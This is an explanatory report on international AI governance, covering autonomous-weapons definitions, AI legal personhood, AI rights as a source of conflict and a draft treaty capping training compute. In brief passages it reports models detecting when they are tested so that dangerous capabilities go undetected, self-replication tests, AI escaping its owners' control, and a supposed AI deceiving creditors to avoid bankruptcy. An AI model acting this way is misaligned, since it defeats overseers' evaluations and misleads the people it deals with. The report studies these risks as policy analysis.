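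The final text creates a new problem, according to EJIL: Talk!, the blog of an international law journal. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, but the final text requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, a sensor may pass data to one computer, which passes a target to another, which directs a missile. Equipment that nobody considers a weapon could therefore count as part of one simply because it can contribute. The definition may also be too narrow. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that an earlier draft would not cover AI that recommends targets to human officers, as Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The final text also appears to leave out such systems, because a person still decides whether to attack.

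### A definition but no treaty

The experts' report went to a conference of the CCW's members in November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations.

On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate". The agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block the result, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out.

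The members agreed on a definition in September but still could not agree in November to negotiate. This suggests a deeper barrier to regulating these weapons than disagreement over definitions, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues had described as one of the main barriers. Between the two meetings, Russia had objected that there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In August, Bangladesh's delegate had made the more general point that arms control is "a calculation of security" and rarely an act of goodwill.

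The definition may also have been easier to agree on because, as Pakistan reminded the group, it does not prohibit or permit anything by itself. If the members attach a ban or a duty to it, each government will have a reason to check which of its own weapons the definition covers, and the arguments about tanks and sensors are likely to start again.

The talks have still been useful. Because the same officials kept meeting, they learned which differences were only about wording, and they produced a text that 128 countries can use as a starting point. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and major changes at the last minute, but it valued the common ground that remained. The text expressly allows the members to later modify the definition and add or exclude types of weapon.

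## If countries disagree on whether an AI system can be a legal person

Governments that disagree about whether an AI model is a product or a weapon still agree that it is a thing, not a person. No country appears to have made an AI system a legal person. If one did, foreign courts could probably handle most of the commercial problems, because they already deal with foreign companies, which are also legal persons. The disagreement would be harder to manage if some countries came to believe that AI systems have interests and others did not. A few researchers have suggested that this could contribute to a war, but that is speculation.

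### Almost everywhere a thing

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) says that the EU's AI Act, the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and official guidance in China and India all treat AI systems as tools under human control. The exceptions have been symbolic. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" to Sophia, a humanoid robot, and Tokyo gave "residency" to a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) calls these gimmicks. In a more serious move that year, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission never proposed this, and by 2020 the Parliament held that AI systems have no legal personality.

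Four American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay critical of these laws, counts related bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Ohio's bill, which would also declare AI systems "nonsentient", was still in a House committee that month, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. In September, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel announced another bill against AI personhood that would also stop people using AI to escape criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered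 a 'person'* (2026).

The sponsors have had different motives. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI", while Ohio's cited the belief that humans bear God's image. Washington State's bill was aimed at rivers. After voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, a legislator responded with a bill against personhood for a long list of things, including AI, weather and atmospheric gases. The votes are therefore weak evidence of what American legislators think about AI's moral status.

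In his Regulatory Review essay, Tony Rost objects that none of these laws expires or provides for a scientific review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, who gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests that such laws should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. Legislatures can repeal a law at any time, so the question is less permanently closed than Rost claims, but an expiry date would force legislators to revisit it.

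### Inventors and artists

Patent offices and courts have already disagreed about whether an AI system can be an inventor, a question close to legal personhood. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. South Africa granted a patent in July 2021, but its patent office checks little more than the paperwork, so nobody there had ruled on whether a machine can invent. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor two days later, but an appeal court reversed this in 2022. The European Patent Office and courts in the United States, Britain and Japan also refused. Brensing notes that the refusals shared the reasoning that only a natural person can be an inventor. In 2024, Germany's highest civil court allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor and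 add that he had used DABUS.

South Africa granted a patent that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container, but this did not make DABUS a legal person. Stephen Thaler, who created DABUS, owns the patent, and DABUS cannot sell it or sue anyone who copies the container. A patent also applies only in the country that grants it, so other governments had no reason to protest. Applicants can lose out, however. An inventor who files in one country normally has twelve months to file elsewhere and keep the original date, but the US patent office will not accept that date if the first application named only an AI system as inventor. A competitor who filed in the meantime could then get the American patent.

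China and the United States have disagreed over copyright in AI-made images. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a user named Li was the author of a picture of a young woman made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Li had written a long list of prompts, adjusted the settings and refined the result, which the court decided took enough intellectual effort to count as authorship. It ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70). But in 2025 a court in China's Jiangsu province rejected a designer's claim over AI-made pictures of children's chairs.

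The US Copyright Office gives less credit for writing prompts. In September 2023 it refused to register a prize-winning picture that Jason Allen had made using at least 624 prompts, because he would not give up his claim to the parts the AI had generated. In 2025 it concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result to be its author. The same picture could therefore have a legal author in China but not in the United States, and an American company could freely copy it at home but need permission to use it in China.

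China and the United States agree that the AI system is not the author. The Beijing court ruled that the system cannot be an author because it is not a person, and a US appeals court reached the same result in March 2025, in another of Thaler's cases. The two countries disagree about how much a human has to contribute to count as the author.

### A convenience, or something owed

A state can grant legal personhood because doing so is useful. For example, a company can own a factory and pay damages, although nobody thinks it has feelings. A state can also recognise a being as a person because it owes that being something, as it does with a newborn child who can't yet perform any duty. Chesterman calls these reasons instrumental and inherent, and points out that people who argue for AI personhood often confuse them.

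Brensing relies only on the instrumental reason. Because legal status is separate from moral status, a state could give an AI system some legal capacities without deciding whether it is conscious. Brensing cites a similar argument by Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who in 2025 described personhood as a "flexible bundle of obligations". For example, an AI system could own money and be sued but have no right to vote or to object to being switched off. Leibo and colleagues were concerned about AI systems that escape their owners' control or whose owners have disappeared. If such a system had its own assets, its victims could claim compensation from them.

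Brensing proposes two layers of companies. The AI system would act through an operating company with a limited purpose. A holding company above it, controlled by people, would bear the ultimate liability and could shut the operating company down. A pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons but that none should do so for now. Businesses would have a reason to shift their risks onto an artificial person that owned nothing, and a court order against it would be "an empty formality". Commerce doesn't need such persons either, because trading programs already make binding contracts on behalf of people and companies. Brensing's holding company is a reasonable answer to the objection about shifting risk. But in that design a human-controlled company pays when things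 go wrong, so it is unclear what the AI system's own legal status adds.

The dispute would depend on why a state had made AI systems legal persons. If it had done so for convenience, it might find another state's refusal to do the same a nuisance, like any mismatch in company law. A state that believed the systems could suffer might regard the refusal as cruel. The companies that build these systems have not ruled out that possibility. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain".

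### Argentina's companies without people

Argentina's government has come closest to creating an AI legal person. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 company law. The bill would create "non-human corporations" that AI agents or robots could run and that would not need human shareholders. BusinessDay notes that the legal person would be the corporation, not the AI system running it.

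Even the most autonomous format for Argentina's planned AI-run companies would involve people, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). A human representative would sign whatever needs a person's signature, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The company would also need a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules applied.

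The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI might behave recklessly because nobody can send it to prison. President Javier Milei replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026) that if AI-run firms are riskier, it matters more that their victims can identify assets to claim. He also saw a contradiction in Harari's argument, because Harari had compared bankruptcy for an AI to death and expected it to do anything to avoid it. Milei suggested that an AI with so much to lose might be more careful than a human executive.

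Milei is right that a company with assets is a better defendant than a program with no owner, but his argument doesn't require the company to have any assets. His point about bankruptcy is weaker, because a system trying to avoid it might hide money or deceive its creditors instead of taking fewer risks. Harari had made a similar point about loopholes, and Milei replied that humans cheat too.

The Argentine government gave way in August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also attributes the change to several weeks of objections. The final wording was still open, and the Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September. Bullrich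 spoke of "physical" people being responsible but also said that a legal person could fill the role on the company's governing body, which would allow another company to be the responsible party.

A similar entity might be possible in the United States without any new law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, add an AI system as a member and then resign, leaving a company with no humans in it. Chesterman considers this a "somewhat tortured" reading of American law.

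### A Munich hospital sues

Suppose Argentina had passed its original bill and an AI system ran a company there with no shareholders. The company has $500,000 in a bank in Buenos Aires and rents servers in Frankfurt. It sells a service that orders medicines automatically to a hospital in Munich. The system orders too little of one drug, which harms two patients and costs the hospital $4 million.

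The hospital's lawyers would first have to establish whether the company exists in German law. English and American courts usually look at where a company was formed, so they would start from Argentine law. For companies from outside the EU, German courts have traditionally looked at where the real head office is. If it is in Germany, they can treat the company as a German partnership or a sole trader, which makes its owners personally liable. This company has no owners, and its management is software that could move from Frankfurt to Dublin overnight. A judge would have to decide where the software manages the company from, probably without precedent.

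The hospital would probably want the court to recognise the company. Otherwise its contract has no other party, and it would have to claim against the human representative who signed the papers or against the promoter. If the court recognises the company, the contract claim is fairly ordinary, since the hospital only has to show that the service was not what it had paid for. The patients, who had no contract with the company, would need to prove negligence or use the EU's product-liability rules. The hospital and the patients might also sue the developer of the underlying model.

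Collecting the money would be harder than winning the case. The hospital cannot seize the servers in Frankfurt because they are rented. It would have to ask an Argentine court to enforce the judgment against the bank account, and even if it got the full balance, it would recover only $500,000 of its $4 million, or 12.5%. A court can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make an ordinary company's shareholders pay, but here there are no shareholders. The promoter has unlimited liability for obligations at the company's formation, which might not include a contract from two years later.

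Ordinary companies also go bankrupt and leave their creditors unpaid, but their directors risk prosecution or a ban from running other companies, which they usually want to avoid. Under the August change, the hospital could pursue another party, though this would help little if that party were a second company with no money.

Germany could protect the hospital without settling whether an AI-run company is a proper legal person. It could require foreign companies of this kind to carry insurance or leave a deposit before selling to hospitals. A $4 million insurance policy would help the hospital more than any ruling on the nature of the company. The EU's AI Act already requires many developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

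### Would other countries recognise an AI person?

Chesterman wrote in 2020, and again in the 2026 draft, that if one state gave AI systems legal personality, other states would probably recognise it. Courts have been flexible about unfamiliar legal persons. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal allowed a ruined Hindu temple to claim a bronze statue of Shiva stolen from its site. The temple was a legal person in India, and the judges accepted this out of respect for Indian law, although no English temple or church building could have sued in its own name.

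Courts also tend to find a defendant when somebody has done harm. Ooki DAO was an online trading organisation that ran on software and its members' votes, with no registered company behind it. The American derivatives regulator delivered the court papers through a help chat box on Ooki DAO's website. In 2023 a federal court in California held that the organisation was a "person" under the relevant statute and ordered it to pay a penalty of $643,542.

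For AI-run companies, these cases support Chesterman's view. The American statutes are an obstacle only if a foreign state makes the AI system itself a legal person. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, is challenging that law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. Even if the law survives, it would probably not stop a Utah court from hearing a case against an Argentine company run by AI, because the company, not the AI, would be the legal person.

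Recognition is also less reliable when a foreign legal status offends local morals, because courts can refuse to apply foreign law that conflicts with their country's basic principles. French courts, for example, long refused to recognise the parents named on American birth certificates after surrogacy. Chesterman's prediction therefore seems right for personhood granted for commercial convenience, but much more doubtful for personhood granted on moral grounds.

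The disagreement would become serious if a creditor wanted the AI system itself. In the Munich case, the model's weights might be the company's most valuable asset, and a German court could order their sale to pay the hospital. If Argentina regarded the system as a person with interests of its own, it might see this as selling a person. The same problem could arise if a copy of a model got onto servers in a country that recognised it as a person, and its American developer demanded it back as property.

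Britain and the United States once disagreed over whether a group of people were legally persons or property. In 1841, enslaved people aboard the American ship *Creole* seized it and sailed to Nassau, in the Bahamas, where slavery was illegal. The British authorities freed them. The American government protested that they were property and demanded compensation, which an arbitrator awarded in 1855. The case shows that such a disagreement can become a dispute between governments, and that they can settle it without a war. It is not a moral parallel, because the people on the *Creole* were human whatever American law called them, while an AI system may have no interests at all.

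### AI rights as a cause of conflict

Predictions of something worse are speculative, because no government recognises rights for AI systems and no dispute of this kind has occurred. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, forecast "social ruptures" in 2024 over whether AI systems are sentient (able to feel). He expected people who believe AI systems can suffer to see others as exploiting them, and to be seen as deluded in return. He also expected countries to differ, much as they now do over the treatment of animals.

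The psychologist Lucius Caviola extended the idea that year with a scenario that might lead to international conflict. In it, the United States gives its AI systems more rights than China gives its own. American companies then build fewer systems, or less capable ones, because they cannot use the systems as freely. China begins to catch up, and some Americans demand an end to the rights on grounds of national security, which divides the country. The United States might also consider attacking China before losing its lead. China's mistreatment of its AI systems could add to the hostility, and politicians who already wanted a conflict could cite it to win public support.

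The treatment of AI could lead to an attack in two ways. It could change the balance of power by slowing American development, and it could give people a grievance or a pretext by angering them. The change in power is the more plausible motive, and it would be the same if the Americans had slowed down for safety reasons. Weakening the rights would also be a less damaging remedy for the American government than war.

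This scenario requires five steps. The United States must grant AI rights, the rights must be burdensome enough to slow development, China must not follow, the American government must consider the lost lead worth fighting over, and the treatment of AI must influence that decision. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all five would be about 3%. The real probabilities are unknown, and the first two steps alone could be much less likely than that.

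Caviola also gave reasons for doubt. Most people might not care, just as most care little about factory farming. Americans have argued bitterly over abortion for decades without a civil war, and women gained equal rights in many countries with little violence. Protecting AI systems from harm might be cheap, or developers might find ways to build useful systems that feel nothing. Caviola still thought the possibility deserved attention because so much would be at stake. He also warned that AI might develop too quickly for attitudes to adjust, since such moral change usually takes generations.

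Public opinion on legal rights for AI is divided. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 38% of Americans favoured legal rights for AI systems that could feel, while more than half were opposed. But people who support a right in a survey may not be willing to make sacrifices for it, let alone fight another country over it.

### Cloning and the fourteen-day limit

Governments have more experience of disagreeing about the moral status of human embryos than about AI. The American states show how differently people can decide what counts as a person. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that under Utah's state policy, "unborn persons" have the same right to life as people who have been born. Utah also denies that AI can be a person.

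In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to draft a treaty against producing cloned babies, known as reproductive cloning. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research as well, because they believed it was wrong to create and destroy human life in a laboratory. Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to leave that decision to each country. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

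In March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on human cloning instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are "incompatible with human dignity", which governments could interpret as they liked. Britain voted against it and continued to allow cloning for research. There is still no global treaty against cloning babies, because the states that wanted one would not separate it from the question of cloning embryos for research. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if some governments insisted that it also settle whether AI systems have interests.

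A limit on embryo research was more successful, although no treaty required it. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days. Around then, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears along the line of the future spine, and the embryo can usually no longer split into twins. Britain made the limit law in 1990, and China put it into national guidelines in 2003. The rule was easy to apply because it only required counting days, and it was acceptable both to people who thought an embryo was only a cluster of cells and to people who thought it deserved some respect.

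Not every country accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research. Germany, for example, prohibits research that destroys embryos at any age. The limit barely restricted scientists for thirty years, since they could not keep embryos alive for nearly that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for about 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on going further and recommended case-by-case review, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

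Nobody has found an equivalent of the primitive streak in AI. A model may describe having feelings because people do so in its training text, and its developer can train it to deny having any. The Regulatory Review reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's researchers found structures resembling emotions that influence their model's behaviour, but cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. Britain and Germany have been able to live with opposite rules on embryo research since the early 1990s, partly because an embryo normally stays in one laboratory. A company, however, could move an AI system from a country that protects it to one that does not in a few hours.

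## What an international agreement on AI stages would need

Embryologists could obey the fourteen-day limit by counting days. No treaty yet contains any of the provisions that a similar limit on AI would need. Governments would have to agree on how to define the stage at which the limit applies, how to measure it and who declares that a model has reached it. They would also need ways to catch cheating, consequences for exceeding the limit, and a procedure for changing it as the technology improves.

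The most detailed attempt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, and their draft would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. No government has proposed anything so strict, but the draft is useful because it specifies details that governments have not. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses.

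### Compute, capability or both

The draft defines superintelligence by capability, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the working limits are on training compute:

- Up to 10^22 operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, it needs approval, and inspectors can monitor the training.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
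- For models that already exist when the agreement starts, further training of more than 10^23 operations is illegal.

The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks these limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model was harmless, whereas the EU lets developers argue that a model above its threshold is not among the most advanced.

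The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for frontier models. It would have blocked the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, since many have public weights that nobody can recall.

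Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly, but no one can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. This is the best argument for limiting compute instead, because testing the finished model is too late if creating it is itself the dangerous step. The main argument against limiting compute is that compute becomes a worse measure of capability every year.

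### How a compute threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and co-authors that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A treaty with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would then not cover equally capable models trained with the smaller amount.

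The average rate of progress hides sudden jumps. Ho and co-authors estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. The average rate may also have risen since 2024, because AI now does some of the research. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 10^24 in two years.

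Meanwhile, developers are using more compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 meant to cover only the leading models would have to rise to about 2 × 10^27 in two years. Over the same period, a threshold meant to cover models with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25.

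These two figures are about 180 times apart, so negotiators have to do more than promise to keep the threshold up to date. They have to decide whether to define the stage by how advanced a model is compared with others or by what it can do. The EU defines its class the first way, so an update there would probably raise the threshold. A treaty against superintelligence would need to define the stage by what a model can do.

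Because compute requirements are falling, the draft would restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Without these restrictions, if requirements fell threefold a year, a developer that stayed at the limit of 10^24 operations could match DeepSeek-V3 after about one year. After four years, it could match a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train today. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Enforcing the restrictions would also require governments to police ideas, which are much harder to find than chips.

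A treaty could instead use training compute to decide which models to test, then assign each one a stage based on its results. This would avoid putting a mediocre model in a high stage just because it took a lot of compute to train. The treaty would still miss a capable model below the compute threshold, and a model can gain abilities after training if its developer finds better ways to prompt it or gives it more computing time for each answer. The threshold would therefore have to be low enough to leave a wide safety margin, and the tests would have to be reliable.

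### Measuring a capability

Current tests are not reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments. The two Chinese laboratories that disagreed about whether models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" on self-replication applied different criteria. Researchers at Fudan University counted a model as crossing the line if it could create a live, separate copy of itself without human help. One model did so in half of the trials and the other in 90%. Shanghai AI Laboratory graded models green, yellow or red, using red for risks serious enough to halt development or deployment, and graded none red. A treaty that made self-replication a red line without specifying the criteria would have allowed either conclusion.

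Existing tests also can't measure some capabilities. For example, if a treaty defined a stage by the ability to do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, METR's tests of May 2026 could not have shown which models had reached it, because the tests were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. Tests with longer tasks would help, but someone has to design them and pay experts to attempt them while the models keep improving.

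Models can also detect when they are being tested. Bello quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that this has become more common, which means "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound" on what its models can do.

Even if a model always does its best, a test can miss a rare ability. Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended network, and a model manages this once in 100 attempts on average. An examiner who runs 100 trials has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. A government that owned the model could run 10,000 trials and expect about 100 successes.

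At present, AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds. The EU's code of practice asks them for risk tiers based on capability, but each company defines its own. Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did when it reworded the one for chemical and biological weapons. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, concludes that a safety floor "isn't a floor" if each laboratory can move it, Bello reports. That is a fair criticism, but a treaty would also need a way to correct bad wording. The company's government would have to persuade other countries to accept a correction, and a rival might prefer a literal reading of the original text.

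Governments have made more progress on measurement than on the other parts of an agreement. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) with nine companies. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also saw value in classifying incidents the same way.

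OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, but Google and the American and Chinese governments did not. It sets no stages or thresholds. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA said it lacked teeth. But governments that later wanted a capability threshold would first need comparable test results, which the declaration could help to produce.

### Who declares that a model has reached a stage

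The draft agreement gives the final say to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. A technical body proposes changes to the thresholds and coordinates monitoring, but either council member can veto its decisions. The technical body's head can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either country could end it by withholding approval.

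The council would be this small because an agreement that either the United States or China rejected would achieve little. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). However, the treaty's other members would have no vote, even on amendments to it.

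A country that suspects another of breaking the rules would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the council would decide. The draft provides no independent court, so if Brazil disputed an accusation, the United States and China would judge it.

An accusation against one of those two would be harder to resolve. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site, which the draft calls a "challenge inspection", needs the council's consensus, so the United States could apparently veto an inspection of an American data centre. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and the accused country has no vote. Scher and colleagues rely more on the two powers watching each other through their intelligence services and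 through inspectors at declared sites.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would divide the work among more institutions. A council would make the political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A separate body would settle disputes, so that an accused country could take its case to someone other than its accusers.

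Negotiators could also let scientists declare a stage and require governments to vote if they want to overturn the decision. No single country could then block a declaration. But the United States and China might not join, since both would be giving foreign experts power over their leading companies.

### What inspectors can count, and what they can't

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to verify. The draft would require each country to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility within 120 days, and to update its list at least every 90 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. An undeclared cluster of 16 chips, working with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and reach the monitored range, and about two years to perform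 10^24 and reach the ban.

A government might hide a larger cluster. The table shows how easily others could find it, according to the draft's commentary, and how long it would need at the same speed, assuming the chips work together without loss of efficiency.

| Hidden chips | How easy to find | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
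| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

To enforce a ban at 10^26, inspectors would mainly need to find clusters of around 10,000 chips, which they could probably do. At 10^24, they would also need to find clusters of a few hundred chips, which they might not be able to do. A lower threshold gives more protection if everyone obeys it, but it is easier to break in secret.

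New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine essential for making them. China's growing domestic chip industry is the main complication.

Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could require slow cables to hinder training. They could also repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. Controls built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take two to five years to develop. Until then, the chips would have to stay off unless inspectors were on site.

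None of this shows how capable an unreleased model is. Bello reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by "an internal frontier model". Outsiders could therefore see some of the results but not the model. The draft would let the technical body test models whose training it had supervised. That appears to leave out models trained before the agreement, which would include the most capable ones.

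One of the draft's assumptions has also weakened since 2025. Its commentary said that monitoring was easier because existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Now that developers use AI for part of their research, a data centre legally running an old model could be doing the research that the draft bans. Scher and colleagues did warn that verification would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

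### What follows, and how the line moves

If a country breaks the draft agreement, the council can demand more monitoring, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions" against members or non-members, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker must act proportionately, explain itself publicly and stop once the threat has gone. Other members promise not to retaliate.

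This would give legal form to the sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to carry out anyway. The rules might prevent some attacks, since a country would have other remedies to try first. But a government whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep its promise, especially if it thought the evidence was wrong. The council would review each attack afterwards, but China or the United States could presumably veto any criticism of its own attacks.

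The more severe the response, the more certain governments need to be that a model has reached the stage. A false alarm wastes a few days if it only prompts an emergency meeting, but it could start a war if a government responds with an air strike. The tests available in 2026 could reasonably support a duty to notify other governments or to pause training while someone repeats the test, but they are too weak to justify force. A treaty could require a report when compute use is high, a pause after a worrying test result, and restrictions after a second, independent result confirms it.

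The draft provides for a review conference every three years, which is slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would drop 27-fold between conferences. The technical body's power to change thresholds more quickly would therefore be very important. Other treaties similarly let their members update technical lists without renegotiating the whole text. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it would also let one country stop the others from tightening them.

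The agreement would deliberately make leaving difficult. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable all its larger chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. These terms would stop a country from building up capacity inside the agreement and then racing ahead. They would also make a cautious government think hard before joining.

### A hospital model under the draft

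Suppose a company in Toronto wants to train a language model for hospitals, with 20 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of text. The usual estimate gives

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is too small to trigger the compute-based duties in California or South Korea, and far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But it is 48 times the level at which monitoring starts under the draft.

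Canada would have to report the training run in advance and give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data, including any patient records. One American and one Chinese inspector would then visit the facility. Both would have to approve the training in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. They would check that the company was using only methods from an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities in the model.

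If the company wanted to use 9 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^24, just over the ban's threshold. The company could ask for an exception, which the draft suggests might be allowed for medical technology, but either council member could veto that too.

Either a Chinese or an American official could therefore stop a Canadian hospital project. The inspectors are supposed to consider only the danger, but a government in a trade dispute might be tempted to delay its approval. The draft would apply one threshold everywhere, which would remove the disagreement over classification but give two countries great power over all the others.

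Scher and colleagues acknowledge several other drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American technological lead, the risk that inspections leak secrets and some risk of authoritarian misuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks, and that an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more dangerously. Whether this is persuasive depends mainly on how likely one thinks extinction is. They also admit that governments still lack the political will for an agreement, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

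### A narrower compact

The Strategic Foresight Group's proposed Global Compact is much less demanding. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, the compact concentrates on four categories of extreme risk. It recommends common safety standards, testing before release and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group unveils AI report*. Developers who took these precautions could keep building more capable models.

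The group's president suggested a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, which is 100 to 1,000 times the threshold for the draft's ban. The Toronto company would then not have to do anything, and inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, which are the ones they can find. Countries could keep most of their existing laws, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would roughly match New York's.

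The compact is therefore more realistic, but others would still have to make the hardest decisions. Testing before release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and even with a common standard, someone would have to decide what happens when a model fails. A fixed threshold at 10^26 would also become outdated in the way described above.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which co-hosted the launch event with the Strategic Foresight Group, says participants considered the Red Cross, the ban on landmines and arms-control agreements as possible examples. The landmine ban is an awkward example for AI because the United States, China and Russia never joined it. The ban still did a lot of good because many other countries had mines to destroy, but an AI compact without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

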